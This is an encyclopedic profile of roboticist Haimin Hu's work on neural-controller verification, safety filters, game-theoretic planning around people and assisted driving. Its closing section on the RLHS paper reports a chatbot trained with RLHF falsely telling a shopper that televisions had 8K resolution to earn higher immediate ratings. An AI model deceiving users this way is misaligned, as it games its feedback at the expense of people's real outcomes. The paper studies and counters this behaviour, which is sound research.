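# Haimin Hu: from control theory to safe human–AI interaction

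## Control theory at ShanghaiTech and Penn, up to 2020

Haimin Hu is a robotics and AI researcher who studies machines that work close to people, such as self-driving cars, drones and walking robots. He earned his doctorate at Princeton in 2025 and then received an appointment in computer science at Johns Hopkins University. In most of his work, he studies how to guarantee that a machine is safe around people without making it too cautious to be useful. In AIhub's *Interview with Haimin Hu* (2025), he asked whether it would be enough for a car to avoid a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time if it did so only by always stopping and waiting for the person to move.

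He came to that question from control theory, the mathematics of steering a physical system by measuring how it behaves. He earned a BEng in Electronic and Information Engineering from ShanghaiTech University in 2018 and an MSE in Electrical Engineering from the University of Pennsylvania in 2020, according to *Haimin Hu*, a profile by xLAB, the Penn laboratory he later returned to as a postdoc.

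### The basic ideas, and a first paper

Control theory describes a machine by its state, the numbers that, together with a command, determine what it will do next. For a car on a straight road, the state can be its speed and its distance to the obstacle ahead. A feedback controller is a rule that turns the current state into a command. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller optimizes a plan for a short time ahead, carries out the first step, measures the new state and plans again.

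The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time if it starts in a given initial set. If no reachable set contains a collision state, no trajectory from the initial set leads to a collision, including trajectories that nobody simulated.

A safety filter is a supervisor that lets a controller act freely and overrides it when its action would make a failure unavoidable. For example, a car moving at 10 m/s whose brakes can slow it by 5 m/s² needs 10²/(2·5) = 10 m to stop. If there is a stationary obstacle ahead, the filter can let the driver act freely while the gap is longer than 10 m, but it must brake at full force when the gap shrinks to 10 m.

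A control barrier function (CBF) expresses the simple filter's boundary with a formula. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. The control action must limit how fast h falls, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. For the car, h = gap − speed²/10 works. Suppose h may fall by no more than its own value per second. At 10 m/s the car then needs no braking at a gap of 20 m, at least 2.5 m/s² at 15 m, and the full 5 m/s² at 10 m. The car therefore approaches the boundary more gradually than it did with the simple filter.

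All of this assumes that the car moves as the model predicts. Wind and imperfect motors can push a real vehicle off its planned path, and an MPC plan that consists of a single path through the state space offers no protection when that happens. Tube MPC instead plans a tube, which is a set of states around the path at each moment, chosen so that the controller can keep the vehicle inside it under any disturbance within stated bounds. Under those disturbances, the vehicle will avoid an obstacle if the whole tube does.

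The drawback is that the optimizer has to handle sets as well as points, which takes more computation. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Real-time tube MPC applied to a 10-state quadrotor model*, which came out of Boris Houska's group at ShanghaiTech while Hu was an undergraduate. The paper combined a recent construction of "forward invariant" tubes (a state that starts inside stays inside) with a fast scheme for nonlinear MPC and automatically generated code. In numerical experiments on a quadrotor model with ten state variables, the controller ran in the lower millisecond range.

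### Reach-SDP: bounding what a neural controller can do

Another way to reduce the computation MPC needs is to train a neural network to imitate it. The network runs quickly, but training doesn't ensure that it respects the limits the optimizer enforced. At Penn, Hu worked on checking such networks before deployment. In *Reach-SDP* (2020), Hu, Mahyar Fazlyab, Manfred Morari and George Pappas presented what they believed was the first method based on convex optimization for computing reachable sets with a neural network in the control loop.

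The physical system in the paper is linear: the next state is A·x + B·u + c, where x is the current state and u the command. The network supplies u, and a clipping step keeps u within the actuator limits. All the difficulty therefore sits in the network, whose units are ReLUs, each of which computes y = max(0, x) from its input x. (Clipping amounts to two more layers of ReLUs, so it needs no separate treatment.)

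The first step replaces each ReLU with quadratic constraints. The equation y = max(0, x) holds exactly when y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy. The last constraint is equivalent to y(y − x) = 0, so y is either 0 or x, and the two inequalities ensure that it is the larger. The method also adds constraints on pairs of ReLUs, since the outputs of two ReLUs can't differ by more than their inputs.

Quadratic inequalities can also describe the set of starting states and a candidate for the next reachable set. The descriptions of the starting set, the network and the candidate each become a matrix. For any actual trajectory, the first two matrices contribute amounts that are zero or positive. If the sum of all three contributions can never be positive, the third must be zero or negative, which means that the next state lies in the candidate set. Finding suitable weights for the constraints, together with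 the tightest candidate, is a semidefinite program (SDP). An SDP is a convex optimization problem over matrices that a computer can solve in polynomial time to any chosen accuracy. The candidate may be a polytope whose facet directions the user fixes, with one SDP per facet to push that facet inward as far as the constraints allow. It may also be an ellipsoid, which suits systems with more state variables.

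A toy case with one state variable shows what the quadratic constraints are for. Let the next state be x′ = x − 0.5·max(0, x), with x somewhere in [1, 2]. Here max(0, x) equals x, so x′ = 0.5x and the exact next set is [0.5, 1]. Bounding the two terms separately puts the first in [1, 2] and the second in [−1, −0.5], which gives [0, 1.5], an interval three times as wide as the exact one. The extra width comes from impossible combinations, such as x = 1 in the first term and x = 2 in the second. To avoid this, a method has to keep the link between the network's input and its output, as the quadratic constraints do.

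The constraints do keep it. Write y for the ReLU's output, so that x′ = x − 0.5y. The inequality y ≥ x gives x′ ≤ 0.5x ≤ 1 at once. The lower bound follows from an identity that anyone can check by multiplying out:

x′ − ½ = ½[(x−1)² − (x−1)(y−1) + (y−1)²] + ½(x−1)(2−x) − ½(y² − xy)

The square bracket is never negative, the middle term is never negative for x in [1, 2], and the last term is zero for a ReLU. So x′ ≥ ½, which recovers the exact interval. Reach-SDP automatically searches for such certificates for all the network's units at once.

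This gives a bound for one time step. The method then solves again from the set it has just computed, repeating this up to the chosen horizon. The system passes the reach-avoid test if the last set lies inside the goal and no set along the way touches a forbidden region. Passing proves that the system meets both conditions, because the computed sets contain the true ones. A failure is inconclusive, because the states that caused it may be ones the system never visits. The test runs offline, though Hu's later work at Princeton also used reachable sets to check neural controllers while the robot was running.

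The paper's first experiment uses a double integrator, a point that moves along a line and takes acceleration as its command. A network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons learned to control it from 2,420 examples supplied by an MPC controller. Reach-SDP proved that from every starting position in [2.5, 3] and velocity in [−0.25, 0.25], the point reaches a small box around the origin in six one-second steps, while staying within the limits of ±5 on position and ±1 on velocity. The proof used eight-sided polytopes that fitted closely around the exact reachable sets.

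The second is a quadrotor with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. Hu and colleagues made its model linear by treating the tangents of the pitch and roll angles as inputs. They trained a network with two layers of 32 neurons on 4,531 samples from a nonlinear MPC controller. The quadrotor starts with its first coordinate at about 4.7 and moves at about 0.95 towards a wall at 5. Using ten ellipsoids, one for each tenth of a second, they proved that it turns away and reaches the goal box after one second. The paper also lists velocity limits of ±1, but the quadrotor cannot meet both these limits and the goal, because its second coordinate starts near 4.7 and has to be at 3.5 or less a second later, so the result is best read as a certificate about position only.

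### Limits, and what later work did about them

Reach-SDP covers only linear dynamics, and Hu and colleagues named nonlinear systems as future work. Its looseness also accumulates, because each step starts from the previous bound, which includes states that no trajectory reaches. In the toy case, repeating the careless calculation from [0, 1.5] gives [−0.75, 1.5], while the true interval is [0.25, 0.5]. The bound is now nine times as wide as the true interval, up from three. Larger networks also require more computation, because the matrices grow with the number of neurons, and the networks in the paper have at most 64 hidden neurons.

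Everett, Habibi and How (2021) reduced the computation time in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. Their method, Reach-LP, replaces the quadratic constraints with two straight lines that bound each ReLU from above and below. Combining these lines layer by layer gives upper and lower bounds on the command that are linear in the measured state, which preserves part of the link between input and output. Linear programs, which are much faster to solve than SDPs, then bound the next state. The sets are looser, but the time saved can be used to split the starting set into pieces and bound each one separately. On networks with ten hidden layers of five neurons, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds and Reach-LP less than one.

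Another response is to give up approximation. In 2022 Zhang and Xu, in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, used a way of writing sets that mixes continuous variables with on/off variables. One such expression can stand for a union of many polytopes, which is the shape that a ReLU network produces, so the reachable sets come out exact. Both groups tested their methods on the double integrator:

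| Method | Everett and colleagues: seconds | Error | Zhang and Xu: seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 | 206 | 108.77 | 0.79 |
| Reach-SDP, starting set split | 347.14 | 19.35 | 5,222.91 | 0.33 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 | 848 | 0.032 | 3.34 |
| Reach-LP, starting set split | 9.87 | 19.87 | 2.297 | 0.23 |
| Hybrid zonotopes | – | – | 0.146 | 0 |

The two error columns can't be compared with each other, because Everett and colleagues measured excess area against a box around sampled states, while Zhang and Xu measured against the exact set after only two steps. An error of 206 also looks odd given the close fit in the original paper. The choice of facets may be part of the explanation, since Everett and colleagues ran their own implementation of Reach-SDP and say that better facet directions would tighten both methods. Even so, splitting plus linear programming was faster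 and tighter than the unsplit SDP in both sets of tests. The exact method looks best here, but in the worst case the number of variables in its sets grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Zhang and Xu had to add a simplification step that makes the sets approximate again.

Some researchers have kept the SDP and improved its constraints. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) fit quadratic constraints to the range of inputs a unit can receive and prove them valid throughout that range. This helps most with smooth units such as tanh. The three constraints for a single ReLU are already exact, so the gains for ReLU networks come from constraints that link neurons and from tighter bounds on each neuron's range.

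The main way to keep looseness from accumulating is to bound several steps at once, which preserves how later states depend on earlier ones. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that this gives tighter sets than going step by step but takes more computation. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) unroll the whole run, including the physics and the network, into one graph. They bound it on graphics processors and split it further only where the bounds are too loose. Their method handles nonlinear dynamics and clearly improves on earlier tools, but they still call scalability "the central obstacle".

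Since 2020, two of the three limits of Reach-SDP have eased a good deal, and the third, the build-up of error over time, has eased less. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, Shen and Chou (2026) bounded the motion of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables in all, over 100 steps in about 0.2 seconds. Their sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as those found by dense sampling. The method is fast enough to run inside an MPC planner, but long horizons remain hard. For a neural quadrotor controller, the computed volume was about 1.9 times the sampled volume at the basic horizon and 18.6 times at a horizon five times as long, excluding runs in which the bound became infinite.

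### Learning a barrier from demonstrations

Reach-SDP checks a finished controller over a fixed number of steps, while a control barrier function can correct any controller for as long as the system runs. At each moment, a small optimization problem finds the command closest to the intended one among those that satisfy the barrier condition. Finding h is hard. For the car, h came from the stopping distance. For two aircraft that must stay apart, a valid h has to account for their headings and how fast they can turn, so the distance between them, though easy to write down, is not enough.

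Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn h from examples of safe behaviour. Alexander Robey and Hu contributed equally to the paper. It assumes a known system of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, and a collection of states paired with the commands that an expert gave in them. The barrier condition requires that in each state some allowed command satisfies

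∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where the left side is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In the car example, α(h) was h itself.

Training imposes three requirements on h, each with a safety margin. First, h must be positive at demonstrated states, except those near the edge of the data. Second, h must be negative in a thin layer around the region that the demonstrations cover, where a computer can sample points without an expert. Third, the expert's command at every demonstrated state must satisfy the barrier condition. The condition requires only that some safe command exist, and the expert has already supplied one. The best demonstrations therefore include steering away from danger.

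These requirements hold only at sampled points, but a guarantee must also cover the states in between. The paper covers them using Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If h is at most −0.3 at every sample in the outer layer, and no state in the layer is more than 0.033 from a sample, then h stays negative throughout the layer as long as its slope is below about 9. The same argument applies to the other two requirements. By the main theorem, if the samples are dense enough given the margins and slopes, the learned safe set is not empty, lies inside the truly safe region, and has a valid barrier function on the region that the demonstrations cover.

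The density condition is the hardest to meet because the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving the spacing takes 4 times as many points in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six. Robey and colleagues reply, correctly, that demonstrations concentrate on the small part of the state space that matters, but the growth is still exponential. The guarantee is also much easier to establish for simpler choices of h. If h is a weighted sum of fixed features, training is essentially a convex problem and the slopes of h are easy to bound. If h is a deep neural network, computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and the only general way they knew to bound how fast the network's gradient changes was to sample it after training.

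They computed every condition of the theorem and confirmed that it held on a problem with two state variables, using 200 random features. The learned safe set was a ring with radii of about 0.23 and 0.4. Trajectories that started well outside the region covered by the theorem also moved into the ring, which is encouraging but not proven to happen in general. In a larger example, two aircraft with six state variables between them had to stay 0.5 units apart. One set of demonstrations came from 400 runs of an MPC controller that used a known barrier function, and another came from people who steered both aircraft in a browser game.

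The method assumes that the model is exact and that the controller knows the true state. In a follow-up without Hu, *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) relaxed both assumptions by adding known error bounds for the model and the measurements to the barrier condition. They tested this version in the driving simulator CARLA, where the controller worked from camera images. The proof still depends on how densely the data cover the states.

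## Doctoral work at Princeton on robots among people, 2020–2025

Hu began his PhD at Princeton in autumn 2020 in Jaime Fernández Fisac's Safe Robotics Lab. Fernández Fisac had joined the faculty that August after working at the self-driving company Waymo. The lab develops theory and algorithms meant to guarantee people's safety around robots, autonomous cars and AI assistants, rather than only make failures rare. Hu defended his thesis, *Game-Theoretic Integration of Safety and Learning for Human-Centered Robotics*, in August 2025, according to the lab.

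At Penn, Hu had to bound the controller's behavior. When a robot works around people, the hard part is that no equation gives a person's next move. A safety guarantee then needs an operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions under which the guarantee holds, including limits on how people may behave. For a car on a highway, the ODD might include the condition that other drivers never brake harder than 8 m/s². Within those limits, a safety filter can guard against the worst thing anyone could do.

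This can make a robot too cautious, because a car that must allow for every possible swerve will rarely overtake. In *From Gambits to Assurances* (2025), a summary of his doctoral research, Hu attributes part of the problem to the planner. If the planner accounts only for the robot's goal, it keeps steering into close calls and the filter keeps overriding it, which makes the robot slower and less comfortable than it would be with a better plan.

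### Planning around the filter

Hu's first remedy was to change the planner rather than the filter. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) gave the planner a model of the filter. When the planner simulates a possible future, it checks whether the filter would step in and, if so, adds a penalty for the emergency manoeuvre. A fast plan that will probably end in hard braking therefore scores badly.

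The planner also has to predict what the person will do. SHARP assumes that people are "noisily rational", meaning that a person picks an action with cost Q with a probability proportional to e^(−βQ). If β is large, the person nearly always takes the lowest-cost action, and if β is close to zero, all actions are about equally likely. The robot cannot directly observe β or the person's goal, such as which lane a driver prefers, so it keeps a belief, a set of probabilities over the possibilities, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action it observes.

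Suppose a car assigns 50% each to "merge" and "stay" for a neighbouring driver, whose car then drifts towards the lane line. If that drift is three times as likely from a driver who means to merge, the weights become 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for "merge" and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for "stay", or 75% and 25% after dividing by their sum. A second such drift would raise "merge" to 90%. SHARP also allows for people changing their minds. If drivers switch intention 10% of the time between observations, the 75% becomes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%.

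Possible futures multiply at every step, so SHARP keeps a tree of at most 70 nodes and favours branches that lead to clearly different outcomes. Solving for a plan took about 60 milliseconds on a laptop. SHARP improved performance by at least 16% on average over a state-of-the-art planner in simulated overtaking and at a simulated intersection, each tested with 50 recorded human trajectories from Waymo's public dataset. Every planner used the same filter and inferred intentions the same way, so the gain came from accounting for the filter during planning. The recorded drivers could not react to the robot, which suits SHARP because its planner assumes that they don't. Hu and colleagues therefore ran 50 more trials with a simulated driver who did react, and SHARP still performed better.

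SHARP answers half of the objection well. A wrong prediction delays the car, but the guarantee still depends on the filter, which doesn't use the predictions. The filter remains as cautious as before. SHARP also doesn't prove that real people stay inside the ODD, and it assumes that the robot accurately observes everyone's position and past actions.

### Acting in order to learn

SHARP learns about people by watching them. A robot can also act in a way that makes them show what they intend, as a driver does by edging towards a gap. Control engineers call this dual control, because one action both moves the system and gathers information.

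An invented example shows when probing is worthwhile. Suppose overtaking carries no penalty if the other driver stays in lane and a penalty of 10 if the driver merges, while waiting carries a penalty of 4. If the driver is equally likely to do either, overtaking has an average penalty of 5, so the car waits. Now suppose the car can edge over first, at a penalty of 0.5, and the driver's reaction reveals whether the driver will merge. The car then overtakes half the time and waits half the time, for an average penalty of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. If the chance of a merge is only 5%, the average penalty is 0.5 for overtaking at once and 0.7 for probing first, so the car should overtake without probing.

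"Explicit" dual control adds a bonus for reducing uncertainty, whose weight engineers have to tune. With a large enough weight, the car would probe even in the 5% case. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) uses "implicit" dual control, which has no bonus. Its planner computes how its actions would change its future beliefs, and information counts only for how much it improves task performance.

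In one simulated trial, this planner overtook a driver in 6 seconds. A planner that inferred intentions only passively stayed behind for the full 10 seconds, because it never found out that the driver would make room. Over 100 trials per setting, the new planner gave a better balance of driving performance and collisions than the alternatives. Its collision rate stayed below 15% even at its least cautious setting, but that is still far too high for a road. The planner penalized collisions heavily but did not forbid them, so it could not guarantee safety. The test also favored the planner, because the simulated drivers followed the same sort of game model that it used to predict them. Planning was also too slow, taking 0.48 seconds per plan with one other person and 4 seconds with three, while the simulation moved in steps of 0.2 seconds.

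In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (2023), Hu, Isele, Bae and Fisac addressed the missing guarantee by adding a safety filter under the dual-control planner. They designed the planner to anticipate the filter, as SHARP does, and tested the combination on one-tenth-scale cars.

### Deception Game: putting belief inside the safety analysis

All of this improved the planner, but the filter still did not account for the robot learning anything new. A filter designed for everything a person might be or want was too cautious, while one that relied on the robot's current best guess for the whole manoeuvre was unsafe whenever the guess was wrong.

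In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) moved the robot's learning into the safety analysis. In their example, a car approaches someone crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The pedestrian can move either way across the road at up to 2 m/s, while the rider can move only one way, at up to 8 m/s. The system's state z now includes both the physical state x (everyone's position and speed) and the robot's belief b. Each action by the person changes both.

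The robot's belief limits what the analysis assumes the person may do next. Under what the paper calls the inference hypothesis, a person never takes an action that fits only types the robot gives a probability below a threshold ε. Suppose ε is 20% and the robot gives "Segway" a probability of 15%. The analysis then leaves out rider speeds for the next step. If the person does something three times likelier for a rider, the probability rises to about 35% and the analysis includes rider speeds again. The car must keep enough room to respond to that change, but not to an 8 m/s dash with no warning. Setting ε to zero restores the fully cautious filter.

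The rest is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The robot tries to reach its target without a collision, and an imagined opponent tries to stop it. The value of a state satisfies

V(z) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(z′) } },

where g is negative in a collision, ℓ is zero or positive at the target, u is the robot's action, d covers the person's permitted actions together with disturbances and measurement errors, and z′ is the next state. In words, the robot can win from z if there is no collision now and either it has arrived or some action leads to a winning state whatever the opponent does. If V(z) is zero or positive, the robot has a strategy that is certain to reach the target safely, as long as the inference hypothesis and the other limits hold.

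"Deception" arises in this set-up because the opponent represents the worst behaviour that the hypothesis permits. The robot's belief is part of the state, so the worst behaviour may be to keep the robot uncertain. This does not require assuming that pedestrians lie. In one simulated trial, the opponent alternated between pedestrian-like and rider-like motion for over four seconds. The car then turned left, and the opponent could keep threatening it only by moving in the direction a Segway could not go. That movement revealed that the opponent was a pedestrian, and the car passed safely in front.

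When the problem has five state variables, a computer can solve the equation accurately on a grid. For larger problems, Hu and colleagues used adversarial reinforcement learning, in which two neural networks, one for the robot and one for the opponent, improve by playing against each other in a simulator. The simulator runs the robot's inference method and keeps the opponent's actions consistent with the inference hypothesis.

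They compared the result with three other policies. The optimistic one guards only against the likeliest type, the contingency policy discards unlikely types for good, and the robust one guards against every type all the time. Each failure rate comes from 1,000 trials:

| State variables | Simulated person | Optimistic | Contingency | Robust | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Obeys the hypothesis | 11% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
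| 5 | Breaks it | 16.4% | 3.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| 18 | Adversary, obeys it | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| 18 | Adversary, may break it | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| 18 | Adversary trained without beliefs | 5.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1% |
| 18 | Noisily rational | 10.3% | 6% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The top row is the strongest evidence for the idea. Deception Game matched the robust policy's perfect record and finished in 4.73 seconds on average, compared with 6.27 for the robust policy and 4.49 for the optimistic one. So a worst-case filter doesn't have to be slow if the worst case shrinks as evidence comes in. This is Hu's answer to the other half of the objection about caution.

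The answer depends on the inference hypothesis, and nothing proves that people obey it. A designer also has to choose ε. When an adversary could ignore the hypothesis, the failure rate in the larger problem rose from 5.7% to 36.4%. The robust policy's rate was much lower, at 8.1%, although it also failed to finish within the 10-second limit in most trials. The hypothesis may be less fragile with ordinary people than with an adversary, and the last row gives some support for this, but those people were simulated too.

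The largest test had 200 state variables. Of these, 192 represented the 64 paths predicted by Motion Transformer, the neural network the car used to predict traffic. When the oncoming car suddenly turned left, the car using the Deception Game policy had already slowed down, and it got through safely. A car that only replanned from each new prediction crashed. The test covered one intersection, and the researchers wrote the target and failure conditions by hand.

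### Learned filters and the black-box problem

The 5.7% in the table is also concerning, because the opponent in that row obeyed the hypothesis. In theory, the robot never fails from any state it can win from, but this guarantee applies to the exact solution, not to a neural network's approximation of it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they lose the guarantee when they use reinforcement learning.

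Adversarial training may not settle on an answer. In one toy game, the controller picks a number θ to raise J = θ² + 2θψ + ½ψ², and the disturbance picks ψ to lower it. The disturbance's best reply is ψ = −2θ, which makes J equal to −θ², so the controller should settle at θ = 0. But while ψ is still near zero, J is close to θ², and the controller can raise it by moving away from zero. If both learn at the same speed, θ and ψ spiral away from zero. They converge to zero if the disturbance learns more than twice as fast as the controller and the steps are small.

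In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this principle. The disturbance learns faster than the controller, and a third network, the critic, learns slowest. The critic scores how well things are going, and its updates account for how the controller and the disturbance will respond to a change in the scores.

Wang and colleagues proved that the three networks converge under certain conditions. The functions involved must be smooth, sampling errors must average out to zero, the step sizes must shrink at suitable rates, and the disturbance must be fast enough relative to the controller. Above all, training must start close to a solution that is at least locally stable. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an untrained network will get that close, or that the solution is the best one. It also covers only the training, so the networks can converge to a controller that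 lets the robot fall.

The physical test used a four-legged Unitree Go-2, a robot with 36 state variables. Wang and colleagues trained one controller with MAGICS and another with ISAACS, the earlier method behind Deception Game, both with simulated tugs of up to 50 newtons. A person then pulled on the real robot. The MAGICS controller kept the robot upright for all 25 seconds under pulls that peaked above 120 newtons, while the ISAACS controller failed under a lower peak. Because the person pulled by hand, the forces differed between the two tests. The comparison was cleaner on a simulated pendulum, where the MAGICS controller won 78.8% of games and a conventionally trained one won 59.6% against the same MAGICS-trained disturbance.

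The neural filters remain opaque, and Hu concedes that they are hard to certify by design. He proposes to treat the network as untrusted and check it while the robot runs. The robot would act only if Reach-SDP or a similar method showed that its next moments were safe. This is sound, because the guarantee comes from the check and doesn't depend on understanding the network. But a walking robot is well beyond the systems that Reach-SDP can handle. The MAGICS experiment relied on the learned value to decide when to intervene, so it doesn't show that such a check can work at that scale.

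### Who goes first when there are many robots

More agents make all of these problems harder. *Who Plays First?* (Hu, Dragotto and colleagues, 2024) studies groups of robots under a coordinator, such as aircraft under air traffic control. It models the group as a Stackelberg game, in which agents commit to their plans in order, each planning around those before it. The order can matter a great deal, and eight aircraft can be ordered in 8! = 40,320 ways.

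Their algorithm, Branch and Play, finds a good order without trying every one. It builds a tree of partial orders, such as "A goes first, the rest undecided". It scores each partial order by assuming that the undecided aircraft avoid A but ignore each other, which should make the total cost too low, if anything. Suppose "A first" scores 3.4, "B first" 3.6 and "C first" 3.5, and that with A first the paths of B and C happen not to cross. Then the group can achieve a cost of 3.4 whichever of B and C goes next. Every order that starts with B or C will have a higher cost, so the algorithm discards those orders without examining them.

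The method provably finds the best order if those scores never overestimate. This condition holds when each aircraft's planner finds its true optimum, but such planners are slow. The experiments used a fast planner that finds only local optima, and a correction that can discard good orders. In the worst case, the search takes as long as trying every order.

In simulations with six aircraft, it brought the last one in after 22 seconds on average, against 32 under "first come, first served", and 2% of runs timed out against 9%. Hu says it runs about 5,000 times faster than brute force and cuts completion time by 35% compared with a leading game solver that ignores order. He doesn't say which test the 35% comes from. The averages in the paper imply a bigger cut against that kind of solver, between 54% and 58% for four to six aircraft.

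Hu and colleagues also ran the algorithm on four miniature trucks. At a roundabout, it made a truck already inside yield to two about to enter. This reversed the usual rule but saved the group time. The trucks could do this because each received the order by radio. Human drivers would have expected the truck in the roundabout to keep going.

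## Assisted driving and language models, 2024–2026

In the work described so far, the robot and the person have separate tasks, and the robot has to keep out of the person's way. Hu's later papers also cover systems that share a task with someone, by correcting a driver's steering or giving advice that a customer acts on.

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argued in *Human-AI Safety* that safety filters for robots could also be used in conversations with AI, because a reply, like a car's acceleration, can look harmless now and lead to an accident later. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the filter changes "take a bowl" to "take a microwave-safe bowl" in case the child picks a metal one. Hu's own papers on language models share the premise that the harm in an answer depends on what the person does next.

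### A safety filter for a human driver

When a last-resort filter, like the one in the stopping-distance example, overrides a human driver, the driver loses agency, meaning control over the car. The filter does not account for what the driver was trying to do, so it may brake at full force when easing off the throttle would have been enough. It also intervenes without warning, causing confusion that pilots and engineers call "automation surprise".

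*Safety with Agency* (2025) presents a filter that makes smaller corrections earlier. Donggeon David Oh and Justin Lidard share first authorship of the paper, which came from Princeton and the Toyota Research Institute. Hu is the third of its eleven authors.

The filter relies on two numbers. Let g(x) be the car's current safety margin, which is its distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller. V(x) is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it takes the safest possible course from now on. Q(x, u) is the same number if the car first carries out the command u and takes the safest course only after that. With x′ as the state that u leads to,

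Q(x, u) = min{ g(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) } and V(x) = max over u of Q(x, u).

These equations don't predict what the driver will do. Hu's earlier filters required assumptions or inferences about what other people would do, but here the system measures the driver's command directly from the steering wheel and pedals. It then uses Q to determine whether the car could still stay safe after that command. The result doesn't depend on the driver's skill or intentions.

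The method doesn't need equations for the car's motion either. A neural network learned Q by trial and error in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, over 12.8 million steps and more than three weeks. The simulator restarts a crashed car at a standstill, where the network can learn little about danger. Oh and colleagues therefore had another program bring the car up to speed and then put it in danger with random or deliberately bad commands. Some of these commands held the throttle fully open, as drivers do when they brake too late.

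While someone is driving, the filter picks the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γ·V(x),

where γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. This is a control barrier function condition for a system that moves in steps. With γ = 0.7, the value used in the study, the guaranteed margin can shrink by at most 30% per step. Suppose V is 2 m. If the driver's command would leave 1.6 m, it passes unchanged. If it would leave only 0.5 m, the filter looks for the nearest command that leaves at least 1.4 m. The limit is then 0.98 m at the next step and 0.69 m at the one after. The filter runs 30 times a second, so a driver can still use up most of the margin quickly, as racing requires. A larger γ makes the ride smoother but changes the driver's commands more, and the researchers settled on 0.7 after trying the filter themselves.

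If Q and V are exact, a permitted command always exists from a safe state, because the safest command has Q = V, which is at least γ·V. The car then stays safe indefinitely. But the learned network only approximates these values, and its errors made the filter's safety record unsatisfactory when it searched among all possible commands. Oh and colleagues therefore restricted the search to 2,000 mixtures of the driver's command and the command of a separately trained emergency policy. The filter makes the smallest correction available among those mixtures, which may not be the smallest possible.

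They tested the filter with 83 people, who drove a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit against one opponent. Twenty-nine had the new filter, 29 had a last-resort filter that used the same learned network, and 25 had no assistance. Everyone drove unaided for five minutes, then in their assigned condition for ten, then unaided for five more. Before the middle session, the researchers told all participants only that they might receive AI assistance, which controlled for the effect of expecting help.

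| Result with the new filter | Compared with no assistance | Compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Confidence in driving safely | Higher | No significant difference |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Higher |
| Smoothness of the drive | No significant difference | Higher |
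| Overall satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

Failures of all kinds fell to nearly zero with the new filter. The evidence that it keeps the car on the track is much stronger than the evidence that it helps the car avoid others. Oh and colleagues did not train the filter against hostile opponents, because that would have ruled out overtaking.

The new filter intervened more often than the last-resort one, during 30.3% of the driving time compared with 19.7%. But its average change to the driver's input was smaller, at 0.184 compared with 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. Drivers using it also felt more in control, so the size of corrections seems to matter more to people than how often they occur.

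Oh and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the filter doesn't compromise agency compared with driving unaided. The unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, and with fewer than 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of agency. The study did show that most of the loss caused by a last-resort filter is avoidable.

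Drivers may also come to depend on the filter. In the last session, lap times got worse in both groups that no longer had a filter, while the unassisted group kept improving. The difference was not significant, but dependence is plausible, since a driver whose late braking never has consequences has little reason to brake earlier. Oh and colleagues suggest adding cues that coach the driver before the filter has to act. This is close to Hu's later interest in AI that improves people's skills.

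### Rating advice after the outcome

A driver feels a bad correction immediately, but someone who takes bad advice may not find out it was bad for weeks. This delay is a problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kind more common. People usually give their ratings right after the conversation, so they have to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess.

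In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang, Hu and colleagues argued that RLHF rewards a model for raising expectations, whether or not the results are good. Liang was the first author and Hu the second. They released the paper in January 2025 and published the final version in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue.

In the paper's main example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. The chatbot trained with RLHF falsely said that two of them did. A shopper who believes this leaves happy instead of disappointed, so the lie gets a higher rating than the truth if the shopper rates the chatbot immediately.

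Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) postpones the rating. A simulated customer reads the conversation and decides what to buy. A language model acting as a "world model" then simulates the consequence, such as a television that arrives without 8K. The evaluator gives a rating only after this simulation, and the false answer now scores badly. The chatbot trained this way told the shopper that none of the televisions had 8K.

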